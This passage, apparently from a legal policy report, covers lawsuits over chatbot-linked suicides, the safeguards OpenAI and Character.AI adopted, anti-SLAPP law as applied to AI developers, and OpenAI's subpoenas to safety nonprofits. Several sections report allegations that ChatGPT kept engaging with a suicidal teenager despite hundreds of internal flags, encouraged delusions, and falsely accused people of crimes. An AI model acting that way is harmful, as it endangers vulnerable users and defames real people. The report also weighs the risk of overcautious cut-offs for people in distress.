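| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies (11th); Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate (16th) | OpenAI announces age prediction (16th) and launches parental controls (29th) |
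| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots (13th); senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's restriction takes effect |
| December 2025 | Attorneys general send a second letter; Adams's heirs sue OpenAI and Microsoft | |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI starts using age prediction in ChatGPT |
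| February 2026 | California coordinates 12 cases | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues; 42 states subpoena OpenAI | |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with the states | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Nine more states sue OpenAI | |

OpenAI's parental controls are the change most plausibly caused by the suits. The company promised them in a blog post on the day the Raines sued and introduced them 34 days later. The Raines had asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and alerts to parents when a child expressed suicidal thoughts. Within five months, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, alerts about acute distress, and software that estimates whether a user is under 18. It did not adopt the Raines' more intrusive requests, which included automatically ending conversations about methods of self-harm and paying for an independent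 monitor.

OpenAI said in early September 2025 that it had already been working on these protections, which is plausible because few companies could design such a system from scratch in a month. The attorneys general had also written to OpenAI and other companies the day before the Raines sued, as the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) records. So the suit probably determined when the controls arrived and influenced what they included, more than it determined whether OpenAI would build them.

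Age prediction had a commercial purpose too. Altman wanted to loosen restrictions for adults, including those on erotic material, and OpenAI could not do that responsibly without a way to identify children. The suits made misjudging a user's age more expensive, but OpenAI might have wanted the software even without them.

Character.AI made its first changes at the same time as Garcia's suit and the publicity about it, so the effects of the suit and the publicity can't be separated. A year later, the company took the much larger step of ending open-ended chats for minors, which it attributed to news reports and questions from regulators. The decision also came two weeks after California's new law and one day after the Senate bill. But much of that coverage and political attention came from the suits, because Garcia and other parents had put their children's conversations on the public record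 and then testified about them. I think litigation deserves much of the credit for this change, though mostly for making the facts known rather than for the damages it threatened.

Meta's experience suggests that publicity can be enough to make a developer restrict its chatbots. Meta did so in August 2025 after press reports about its internal rules and an outcry from politicians, although no family had sued it over a chatbot-linked suicide. But Meta was already defending large suits over social media and children, so it had unusually good reasons to be careful.

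Litigation is a weaker explanation for the retirement of GPT-4o. The coordinated cases focus on that model, but OpenAI said that few people still used it, and companies routinely replace old models. Litigation's role in ChatGPT for Teens is harder to judge because OpenAI was under several pressures at once. It came two months after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena, and in the same month as Meta's settlement.

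California's law makes some of the protections compulsory. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and must remind minors to take breaks, whether or not anyone has sued them. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which somewhat simplifies the claim for a family that would have struggled to put a dollar figure on its loss or to find a lawyer.

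### Whether the changes protect people

Most of these changes are harm-reducing in design, but there is little evidence about how well they work.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 percent of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. That is a real improvement, but OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the test, which measured the chatbot's answers and not what happened to people. Because the conversations were chosen to be hard, the results also can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

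In a post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. The people most at risk may be those who talk to a chatbot for hours, and a test made of short conversations would miss the problem.

Parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts, and a teenager can open another account. They probably help most in families where the parents are already watching closely. Age prediction doesn't need a family's cooperation, so it is the more promising protection for everyone else, but it will sometimes mistake a child for an adult. Character.AI's restriction also depends on identifying children correctly. When it works, it removes the risk from open-ended chats on that app, though some teenagers will go to an app with fewer rules.

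The changes also focus on children, though many of the people in these suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists the ages of the five people who died in the first eight cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls would not have helped the three adults. Adults have a stronger claim to privacy and autonomy, so a company cannot alert their relatives as readily. The important change for them is making the model stop encouraging delusions and respond well to someone in distress.

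These safeguards can also harm users. Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of their parents, and alerting the parents could put them in danger. For others, the chatbot may be their only source of encouragement, and some users may be alive partly because of it. People whom a chatbot has helped do not sue over it, so courts hear almost entirely about cases in which one may have made things worse. A developer that responded only to lawsuits would end too many conversations, just as one worried about defamation would block too many names.

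### Copyright blocks and conversations about self-harm

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped their son Adam's conversations because it already stopped others. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to identify dangerous conversations, end them and send them to a human reviewer. They allege that OpenAI used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm. The complaint adds that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content.

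OpenAI has publicly discussed its safeguards in general more than this comparison. In its August 2025 post, it said that it had trained ChatGPT since early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy, and that the chatbot referred suicidal users to crisis lines. By this account, the company deliberately chose a safeguard that kept the conversation going. It had good reason to, because someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a flat refusal as another rejection and may not look for help elsewhere.

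The two kinds of block also differ technically. A filter for copied text can compare an answer with known books and articles, and the context of the request hardly matters. A filter for suicidal intent has to distinguish a person in danger from a novelist, a nurse or a grieving friend. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of the 1.2 million users at risk each week and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 799 million. It would flag about 9 million people, only 12 percent of them at risk. Showing them all a crisis line would do little harm, but cutting them off or sending their conversations to human reviewers would be much harder to justify.

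That arithmetic applies to a single ambiguous message, which was not Adam's situation. A system that has flagged a user's messages hundreds of times is far less likely to be raising a false alarm. OpenAI could have responded gently to the first few messages and required human review after repeated ones. It could also have refused every request about methods while continuing to talk about everything else. If the Raines prove that the flags existed and that no one acted on them, the comparison with copyright will help them show that a safer design was feasible, which is valuable in a product liability case.

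A copyright filter stricter than OpenAI's self-harm safeguards might only mean that copying is easier to detect. To prove that OpenAI cared more about publishers than about children, the Raines would need internal evidence, such as how many engineers worked on each problem, how many failures the company tolerated before release, and whether anyone rejected a stronger self-harm safeguard because it would reduce use of the product. Discovery could produce such evidence.

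Still, the legal incentives in 2024 and early 2025 favored copyright owners. Publishers could claim statutory damages, and the New York Times could easily afford to pursue its case. A family had to prove that a chatbot caused a death, under legal theories that no court had accepted before May 2025, and had to find a lawyer willing to work for years without pay. A company that set its priorities by legal exposure alone would have addressed copying before injuries to users. The coordinated cases and the state suits have since narrowed that gap by making such injuries much more expensive for OpenAI.

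## Anti-SLAPP laws: who can end a weak speech suit early

Discovery helps families who need to learn what OpenAI's employees knew, but a company that sues a critic may want discovery because it makes the critic spend money. Law professor George Pring and sociology professor Penelope Canan named such a case a SLAPP, for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". A plaintiff who expects to lose in court may still succeed in silencing the critic. California passed a law against these suits in 1992, and most states now have one.

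### How California's section 425.16 works

California's anti-SLAPP law (*Code of Civil Procedure section 425.16*, on Public.Law) gives a defendant 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a special motion to strike. Discovery stops when the defendant files the motion, although the judge can allow specific requests for good cause. The court should hear the motion within 30 days unless its calendar is too full.

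The defendant has to show that the claim arises from protected activity. Protected activity includes statements to a legislature, a court or another official body, and statements about an issue that such a body is considering. It also includes public statements on an issue of public interest, and any other conduct that furthers free speech on such an issue. The court doesn't consider at this step whether the claim has merit.

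If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning, but this doesn't require a better-than-even chance. Trissell, LiMandri and colleagues explain in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas More Society in Support of Petitioners* that California's courts thought judges would violate the right to a jury if they weighed disputed evidence. So the judge asks only whether the claim is legally valid and whether the plaintiff has enough evidence to win if a jury believed all of it.

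This is still much harder than surviving an ordinary motion to dismiss. Robby Starbuck got past Google's motion in Delaware on allegations alone. Under California's test, he would have had to produce evidence before discovery.

A plaintiff who loses the motion cannot rewrite the complaint and try again, and must pay the defendant's legal fees. A defendant who loses owes the plaintiff's fees only if the motion was frivolous or meant purely to cause delay. Either side can appeal the ruling immediately, and the state's supreme court held in 2005 that a defendant's appeal pauses the rest of the case.

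An immediate appeal can end a suit that the trial court allowed to continue. Law360's *'Quiet On Set' Makers Beat Producer's Libel Fight On Appeal* reports that a California appeals court reversed a lower court and threw out a television producer's defamation suit over a documentary series. Without that appeal, the filmmakers would have had to go through discovery, and probably a trial, before a higher court reviewed the case.

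### How the motion changes a settlement

Suppose a company demands $10 million from a small research group over a critical report. The company has a 1 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The expected award is $100,000, so the company would lose $900,000 on average by going to trial. The group would pay up to $1.1 million to avoid a trial if it believed the company would go that far. A rich company might go to trial anyway, since frightening its other critics could be worth more than $900,000.

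Now suppose the group can file an anti-SLAPP motion that costs each side $100,000 and has a 95 percent chance of success. If the motion succeeds, the company pays both sides' costs. If it fails, the claim is probably stronger than it looked, so we assume the company then has a 20 percent chance of winning, which keeps its overall chance at 1 percent. The option to file this motion lowers the most the group would pay to settle from $1.1 million to $155,000.

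The company's expected loss also falls, from $900,000 to $145,000, because a judge will probably end the case before either side spends much. In this example, the law makes a SLAPP cheaper to bring as well as to resist. But the company gets far less for its money, because the group ends up paying nothing 19 times out of 20.

The fee award also helps the group find a lawyer. A lawyer who expects to win the motion can take the case without charging the group and collect fees from the company if the motion succeeds.

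The motion has little effect on a strong claim. If the company had an even chance of winning the $10 million and was sure to survive the motion, the settlement range would widen only from $4–6 million to $3.9–6.1 million. An immediate appeal costing each side another $150,000 would widen it to $3.75–6.25 million. Delay hurts a plaintiff with a good case more than the added expense does, because the rest of the case stops while the appeal is pending.

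### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies online hate speech and misinformation. Elon Musk's social network X sued it in federal court in California in 2023, after CCDH published reports critical of X. According to EFF, a digital rights group that supported CCDH, X claimed that the way CCDH collected posts from the site breached a contract and violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. X didn't sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove falsehood and actual malice.

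Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the whole suit on March 25, 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his conclusion: "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X had told him at a hearing that it wanted to protect its users' privacy. Breyer answered, according to Courthouse News, that nobody could read the complaint without seeing that X cared far more about what CCDH had said than about how CCDH gathered data. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses Elon Musk’s lawsuit against anti-hate watchdog on free-speech grounds* (2024) reports that he also refused to let X amend the complaint and dismissed its claims against a second nonprofit, the European Climate Foundation.

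The anti-SLAPP law could not end the whole suit because it doesn't apply to federal claims, so the court had to use the ordinary rules to dismiss the anti-hacking claim. A plaintiff who adds a plausible federal claim can therefore keep a critic in court even after losing on everything else.

X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned "unlawful access to and scraping of X's data" and that CCDH was an activist group rather than a news organization (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The appeals judges seemed unconvinced at oral argument. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could owe anything for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after Breyer's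 decision.

So the law worked, but CCDH was not a typical small defendant. The listing for *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) shows that two law firms represented CCDH, and that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were among the groups that filed briefs supporting it. A lone researcher without that help might have agreed to withdraw the report.

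The appeal matters to people who test AI systems because they often need to send a chatbot thousands of automated questions, which a developer's terms of service may forbid. A developer that disliked the results could bring the same kind of contract claim that X did. An anti-SLAPP motion can only strike a claim, so it would help a researcher who is sued this way but not one who is subpoenaed in someone else's suit.

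### Why the shield is weaker in federal court

Federal courts often hear claims under state law, usually because the two sides come from different states. They apply the state's substantive law, which determines who owes what to whom, but follow federal procedure. An anti-SLAPP law is partly substantive and partly procedural, and the federal appeals courts disagree about how much of it, if any, applies in federal court.

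The federal appeals court for the First Circuit, in New England, applies anti-SLAPP laws. The courts for Washington, D.C., and for the Second, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which include New York, Texas and Georgia, do not. Praskievicz, in *Brief in Opposition*, traces their reasoning to a 2015 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice. Kavanaugh wrote that the federal rules already determine what a plaintiff needs to reach a trial, and that they do not require showing a likelihood of success.

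The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has tried to keep part of the law, with a result that one of its judges called "a hybrid mess". If the motion challenges the complaint itself, judges apply the usual test for a motion to dismiss. If it challenges the evidence, they apply the test for summary judgment and allow discovery first. A winning defendant still recovers fees.

The table applies these rules to the research group from the earlier example. It assumes that discovery accounts for $400,000 of each side's $1 million trial cost, and that a judge who grants the motion makes the company pay for all the work done so far.

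| Court | Company's expected loss from suing | Most the group would pay to settle | What the group must spend before a ruling on the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anti-SLAPP law | $900,000 | $1.1 million | No such motion |
| California state court | $145,000 | $155,000 | $100,000 |
| Federal court in California, with discovery first | $905,000 | $155,000 | $500,000 |

The group should end up equally well off in either California court because it will probably get its money back, but in federal court it has to find five times as much in the meantime. A group with $300,000 in the bank would run out before the judge ruled and might settle a case it was almost certain to win. The fee rule protects only defendants who can pay their costs until they are reimbursed, so those with less money depend on the pause in discovery.

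The Ninth Circuit weakened the law further on October 9, 2025, in *Gopher Media v. Melone*. Praskievicz, who represents a small San Diego pizzeria in the case, describes a feud over parking spaces between the pizzeria and Ajay Thakore, a wealthy online influencer. Thakore's marketing company allegedly posted more than 140 fake reviews online, which lowered the pizzeria's Google rating from 5 stars to 2.9. Thakore and his company then sued for $10 million, and the pizzeria filed claims of its own. More than two years later, with a trial approaching, Thakore and his company moved to strike the pizzeria's claims as an attack on free speech.

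The trial judge found that the reviews were part of a private quarrel and had nothing to do with any public issue. Thakore appealed immediately, as Ninth Circuit precedent had allowed since 2003. Eleven judges unanimously overruled that precedent. They reasoned that reviewing an anti-SLAPP ruling requires getting into the merits of the case, and that a defendant can still appeal at the end and recover fees. The facts of this case support their reasoning, since an immediate appeal would have let the richer side postpone a trial it had reason to fear. For a small defendant with a good motion, however, an appeal after the trial may come too late.

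The Ninth Circuit left open whether federal courts should apply California's anti-SLAPP statute at all (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP*, 2025). Four of the eleven judges on the case wrote separately that federal courts should not. On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Review Dismissal Of Appeal In Anti-SLAPP Online Review*, 2026).

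Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Takes Sting Out of California Anti-SLAPP Law Again* observes that the choice of court now matters a great deal. Plaintiffs choose first, and a defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court but never from federal to state court. X's litigation against Media Matters, another watchdog that had criticized it, shows how a plaintiff can use this advantage. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months. One was a federal court in Texas, and the state's anti-SLAPP law has not applied in federal court since 2019.

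### Whether Berk v. Choy settles the question

A Supreme Court decision about medical malpractice suits may end anti-SLAPP motions in federal court. Delaware requires anyone suing for medical malpractice to file a statement from a medical professional that the claim has merit. In *Berk v. Choy*, decided on January 20, 2026, all nine justices agreed that this requirement does not apply in federal court (SCOTUSblog's *Berk v. Choy*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Rule 8 of the federal rules, which requires only a short statement of the claim, "sets a ceiling" on what a court can require about the claim's merits at the start (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That State Expert-Affidavit Requirements For Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026)).

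The argument for extending *Berk* to California's law is that it also requires evidence of merit early in the case, and far more of it than one expert's statement. If Rule 8 forbids the smaller demand, it should forbid the larger one. Ehrlich (2026), in *How Berk v. Choy validates 25 years of Ninth Circuit dissents*, argues that the Court's analysis applies "with equal force" to California's law, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also reads the decision as a sign of how the justices may treat anti-SLAPP laws. Calling the law substantive doesn't answer this argument, because under *Berk* a valid federal rule overrides a conflicting state law, whether substantive or procedural.

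The best reply depends on the Ninth Circuit's compromise. Judges there have replaced California's test with the federal ones, so a plaintiff no longer has to show more than the federal rules require. They still award fees, and no federal rule says that a defendant who defeats a suit over speech must pay its own lawyers. Thakore's side made a version of this argument, citing an old Supreme Court case that had applied a state law on fees. Praskievicz answered that a fee provision cannot save the rest of the statute. California's wording gives him some support, because it awards fees to a defendant who wins a "special motion to strike", and it is hard to see how anyone could win that motion if federal courts cannot hear it.

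Critics can also argue that extending *Berk* would give people with weak claims against speakers one more reason to sue in federal court, because the anti-SLAPP law would no longer apply there. Federal courts follow state substantive law largely to discourage this kind of forum shopping. But that concern matters little once a federal rule directly answers the question, and in *Berk* the justices thought Rule 8 did.

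So far the Ninth Circuit and its trial courts have continued to handle anti-SLAPP motions as they did before *Berk*. Five weeks after that decision, the Ninth Circuit (2026) reviewed a motion under Nevada's similar law in Wealthy, Inc.'s suit against Spencer Cornelia and his media companies. In March a federal trial judge in California noted in *Left v. Anson* that *Berk* had neither discussed the state's anti-SLAPP law nor directly overruled the Ninth Circuit's precedents. Trissell and colleagues, whose client wants these laws out of federal court, complain that the Ninth Circuit kept deciding such motions even after lawyers had pointed it to *Berk*.

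Wealthy asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Vockrodt and Brook (2026) objected that anti-SLAPP laws put a heavier burden on plaintiffs. The Court denied the petition on October 5, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wealthy, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Spencer Cornelia, et al* (2026). Refusing to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision, so the appeals courts still disagree, and a speaker's protection in federal court still depends largely on where the plaintiff sues.

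### Whether a chatbot's answer qualifies

To use one of these laws, an AI developer would have to show that the suit arises from its own exercise of free speech on a public issue. No American appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's answer meets that description. In the Garcia case against Character.AI, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that chatbot output is speech.

Developers have a reasonable argument that California's anti-SLAPP law protects them, because it covers "any other conduct" that furthers free speech. A company might not need to show that anyone there chose the model's words. It could argue that building a tool to answer people's questions about politics furthers their discussion of politics.

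However, a company that calls an answer its own speech has a harder time claiming that somebody else provided the information, which it would need to show for immunity under Section 230. Calling the answer its own speech also helps the plaintiff prove that the company published the statement. A defendant can plead inconsistent defenses, but a judge will notice the inconsistency.

The public-issue requirement may be the greater obstacle. In 2019 the California Supreme Court denied protection to DoubleVerify, a company that sold advertisers reports labeling some websites as carrying pirated or adult material. Although piracy is a matter of public interest, the court reasoned that DoubleVerify had sold the reports confidentially and that they were not part of any public discussion. A chatbot's private answer to a paying subscriber closely resembles those reports. A summary that Google shows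 to everyone who searches for a well-known activist is closer to a newspaper article. On this reasoning, a developer would have a better chance of meeting the requirement against Starbuck than against a job applicant whom a chatbot had falsely called a criminal.

### The exemptions

California's legislature narrowed the state's anti-SLAPP law in 2003 after finding "a disturbing abuse" of it (Counsel Stack's *California § 425.17*). Under the exemption for commercial speech, a company cannot use the law to defend factual claims it makes to customers about its own products or a competitor's. If a plaintiff sues OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT as safe, an anti-SLAPP motion will probably fail. But the exemption doesn't apply when ChatGPT falsely accuses a radio host of a crime, because that statement isn't about OpenAI's business or a rival's. It could apply if Google's chatbot told users that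 ChatGPT leaked their conversations and OpenAI sued.

Another exemption covers suits brought solely in the public interest. The plaintiff cannot ask for more than the rest of the public would get, and the suit must enforce an important right at a cost out of proportion to the plaintiff's own stake. A nonprofit seeking only a court order for better age checks might qualify, but parents seeking damages for their child's death would not.

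Section 425.16 also excludes enforcement suits that the attorney general and other public prosecutors bring in the name of the people of California. Developers therefore could not use it if California filed a suit like those other states have filed against OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI and Google did not file these motions

Neither OpenAI in *Walters* nor Google in *Wolf River* filed an anti-SLAPP motion, although such motions are routine in defamation cases. The suits were brought in Georgia and Minnesota, which both have strict anti-SLAPP laws (Vu 2025, *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*). Both companies moved their cases to federal court, which made the motion unavailable in Georgia, because the Eleventh Circuit doesn't apply these laws, and doubtful in Minnesota.

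That explains only part of it. The *Walters* case went back to Georgia's state courts, where an anti-SLAPP motion would have required Walters to produce evidence at the start. He had suffered no harm, so OpenAI might have won much sooner and made him pay its legal fees. Perhaps its lawyers doubted that a private chat with one journalist counted as speech on a public issue. Google would have gained less from such a motion, because Wolf River already had evidence of cancelled contracts.

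Winning on these questions would still not help developers in their most expensive cases, because they cannot use state anti-SLAPP laws to strike federal claims, including copyright claims. Anthropic could not have used one against the authors who won $1.5 billion, and OpenAI cannot use one against the New York Times's copyright claims.

### A law for small speakers in the hands of large companies

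A broad reading of anti-SLAPP laws could do the most damage in injury suits under state law. If a California judge decided that ChatGPT's conversations were OpenAI's protected speech on a public issue, parents suing over a death would have to produce evidence for every part of their claim while discovery was frozen and they couldn't get the company's files. If they failed, they would owe OpenAI's legal fees, which could easily exceed everything they had. The statute would then deter injured people from suing, although legislators meant it to stop rich plaintiffs from scaring people out of speaking.

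Large companies already use the anti-SLAPP law. Warner Bros. Discovery was among the defendants who won the case over the documentary, and Thakore tried to use the law against a pizzeria.

Defenders of the law can answer that it should protect defendants of any size, as it does now. A big studio that can cheaply defeat a bad defamation claim is more willing to make a documentary about powerful people, and its audience benefits. Plaintiffs with good claims need only show evidence that would be enough to win if a jury believed it. The law also protects individuals, including those sued by wealthy technology executives. *Victory! California Appeals Court Refuses to Revive Surveillance Tech CEO’s Meritless Lawsuit* (Noble, 2026) describes one such case, against a journalist.

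This answer is convincing when the evidence is public or already in the plaintiff's hands, as it usually is in a dispute over a film or an article. It is much weaker in a suit over how a company built its AI, because the defendant normally holds the evidence. Judges can partly fix this by allowing limited discovery while the motion is pending. For example, a judge could let a family request OpenAI's test results on suicidal users but not every engineer's email. Judges could also avoid most of the problem by treating a private conversation with a chatbot the way they treated DoubleVerify's private reports.

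### The European Union's directive

The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. Supporters call it Daphne's Law, after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Under the directive, courts must be able to dismiss a "manifestly unfounded" claim against someone who has spoken on a matter of public interest, and the plaintiff has to show that the claim is not manifestly unfounded. A judge can also make the plaintiff put up money for the defendant's costs in advance, which, unlike an American fee award, helps a small defendant before the case ends.

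The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a purely local suit by a German company against a German blogger can fall outside it. But it also addresses abusive suits filed outside the EU. X, for example, sued CCDH and the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch foundation, in California. If an American company brought an abusive suit like that once the new rules applied, a Dutch foundation could ask a Dutch court to make the company pay for the harm and the legal costs.

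Unlike California's law, its definition of an abusive suit also mentions an imbalance of power between the parties. An AI developer could still ask for early dismissal of a hopeless claim, but it would have trouble convincing a judge that a bereaved family's suit was abusive.

Member states had until May 7, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Malta did so first, in 2024. Most of the others still had no such law in force at the end of 2025.

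## Legal pressure on advocates of caution: OpenAI's subpoenas and the slowdown antitrust suit

Calling for more caution on AI has led to legal bills for both nonprofits and developers. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits, most of which had criticized its plan to become a for-profit company. Anti-SLAPP laws help people who are sued over something they said, but they do little for someone subpoenaed in a case between other parties. In 2026 chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI and three other developers whose leaders had publicly supported slowing AI down.

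### What OpenAI asked the nonprofits for

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and now owns one of its main rivals. He sued to stop the company's restructuring, and OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. OpenAI then used discovery to look for people who might be working with him.

Encode, a nonprofit with three employees, had filed a brief in the case arguing against the restructuring. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. In August 2025 OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinnertime, while legislators were still debating SB 53.

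OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them. Six dealt mainly with possible links to Musk or Meta, or with bids to buy OpenAI. The other three went much further, asking for the name of every Encode donor, with amounts and dates; all documents about OpenAI's governance; and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

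The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston, received similar demands about its donors and OpenAI's structure. It had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the other known recipients as the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates about two other California bills.

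### Whether Musk explains the requests

Kwon said it was strange for a safety group to side with Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind its critics. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the aim was to find out who funded the groups and whether those funders owned stakes in rival companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

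OpenAI had some reason to ask whether Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against it, since that would have supported its counterclaims. He had offered $97.4 billion for its assets, and he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But some of OpenAI's suspicions were far-fetched. It suspected a link between Musk and CANI because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street.

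Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and had campaigned with several of the groups, accepted that the company could ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if the requests were narrow. He pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed who had funded it, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates had filed no brief at all. All these groups had publicly criticized Musk.

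Musk does not explain the broadest requests well, since they would cover Encode's emails with a state senator about whistleblowers even if those emails never mentioned him. Kwon replied that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the two sides' lawyers then narrow. Discovery often works that way, but the recipient needs a lawyer to negotiate the narrowing. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly, rather than set out to harass anyone. But Kwon defended the requests once they became public.

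### What protects an outsider to the case

An anti-SLAPP motion does not fit here, because a subpoena makes no claim against the person who receives it. Kwon defended OpenAI by stressing that the company had taken no separate legal action against Encode or Calvin, which also meant that they had no claim to ask a court to strike.

A subpoena recipient's cheapest protection is a written objection. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a recipient who objects in time, usually within 14 days, can withhold the disputed documents unless the sender gets a court order. Encode objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon's account is largely consistent with this. He said Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that discovery had closed, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Johnston also avoided handing over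 everything OpenAI had requested. OpenAI therefore seems to have learned very little from either group, and neither Calvin nor Kwon mentions any evidence that Musk was funding Encode.

A recipient can also file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel the subpoena. The judge must cancel or narrow the subpoena if it imposes an undue burden, and will consider whether the sender could get the same information from someone in the case. When plaintiffs suing OpenAI wanted to question Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, his lawyers argued in the *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025) that he had no unique information about OpenAI and that the plaintiffs had not first tried to get the information they wanted from the company. The nonprofits could have made a similar argument, since OpenAI could ask Musk about his donations and already had its own governance records.

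The First Amendment gives advocacy groups further protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama force the NAACP to reveal its members, who risked losing their jobs or being attacked. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to a ballot campaign's internal messages. A group first has to show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining it or speaking freely within it. The sender of the subpoena must then show that the information is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is carefully tailored. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI and not a lawyer, thinks several of the requests would have failed on these grounds. He is probably right about the requests concerning the donor list and SB 53.

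Subpoena recipients are least protected against legal fees. A judge can make a lawyer who carelessly imposes an undue burden pay the recipient's costs. If a judge orders a recipient outside the lawsuit to comply over its objection, the sender must cover any significant expense of complying. The Ninth Circuit held in 2013 that $20,000 was significant for Legal Voice, a women's rights group. But if a group objects and hears nothing back, there is no order requiring the sender to pay, and the group normally pays its own lawyer, unlike the winner of an anti-SLAPP motion.

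The court did restrain OpenAI, though not by ruling on these nonprofits' objections. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, further discovery into Musk's bid and any role Meta had played in it. Field quotes the court's concern about how much discovery OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". The ruling undercut the request about the bid but did not settle whether a company can demand an advocate's messages about a bill. No judge had to decide that question because OpenAI did not respond after Encode objected.

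In January 2026 the trial judge sent Musk's claims to a jury (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). No verdict could repay the nonprofits, because they were not parties to the case.

### What the subpoenas cost, and whether they silenced anyone

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. A 40-hour fight over a subpoena would cost more than a quarter of that, $21,000, at the average rate of $525 an hour that intellectual-property lawyers charged in 2024. OpenAI could reuse much of the same text for each group. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He compared the subpoenas to Musk's suits against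 nonprofits that criticized X.

Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance afterward. He says every insurer turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. This could matter more than the legal bill, since a watchdog without insurance has to be more careful about everything it publishes. His account rests on his word, but it is the most specific evidence of lasting harm.

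The evidence that anyone stopped speaking out is much weaker. Encode kept campaigning for SB 53, which became law that September, and Johnston went on criticizing OpenAI. The subpoenas also embarrassed the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

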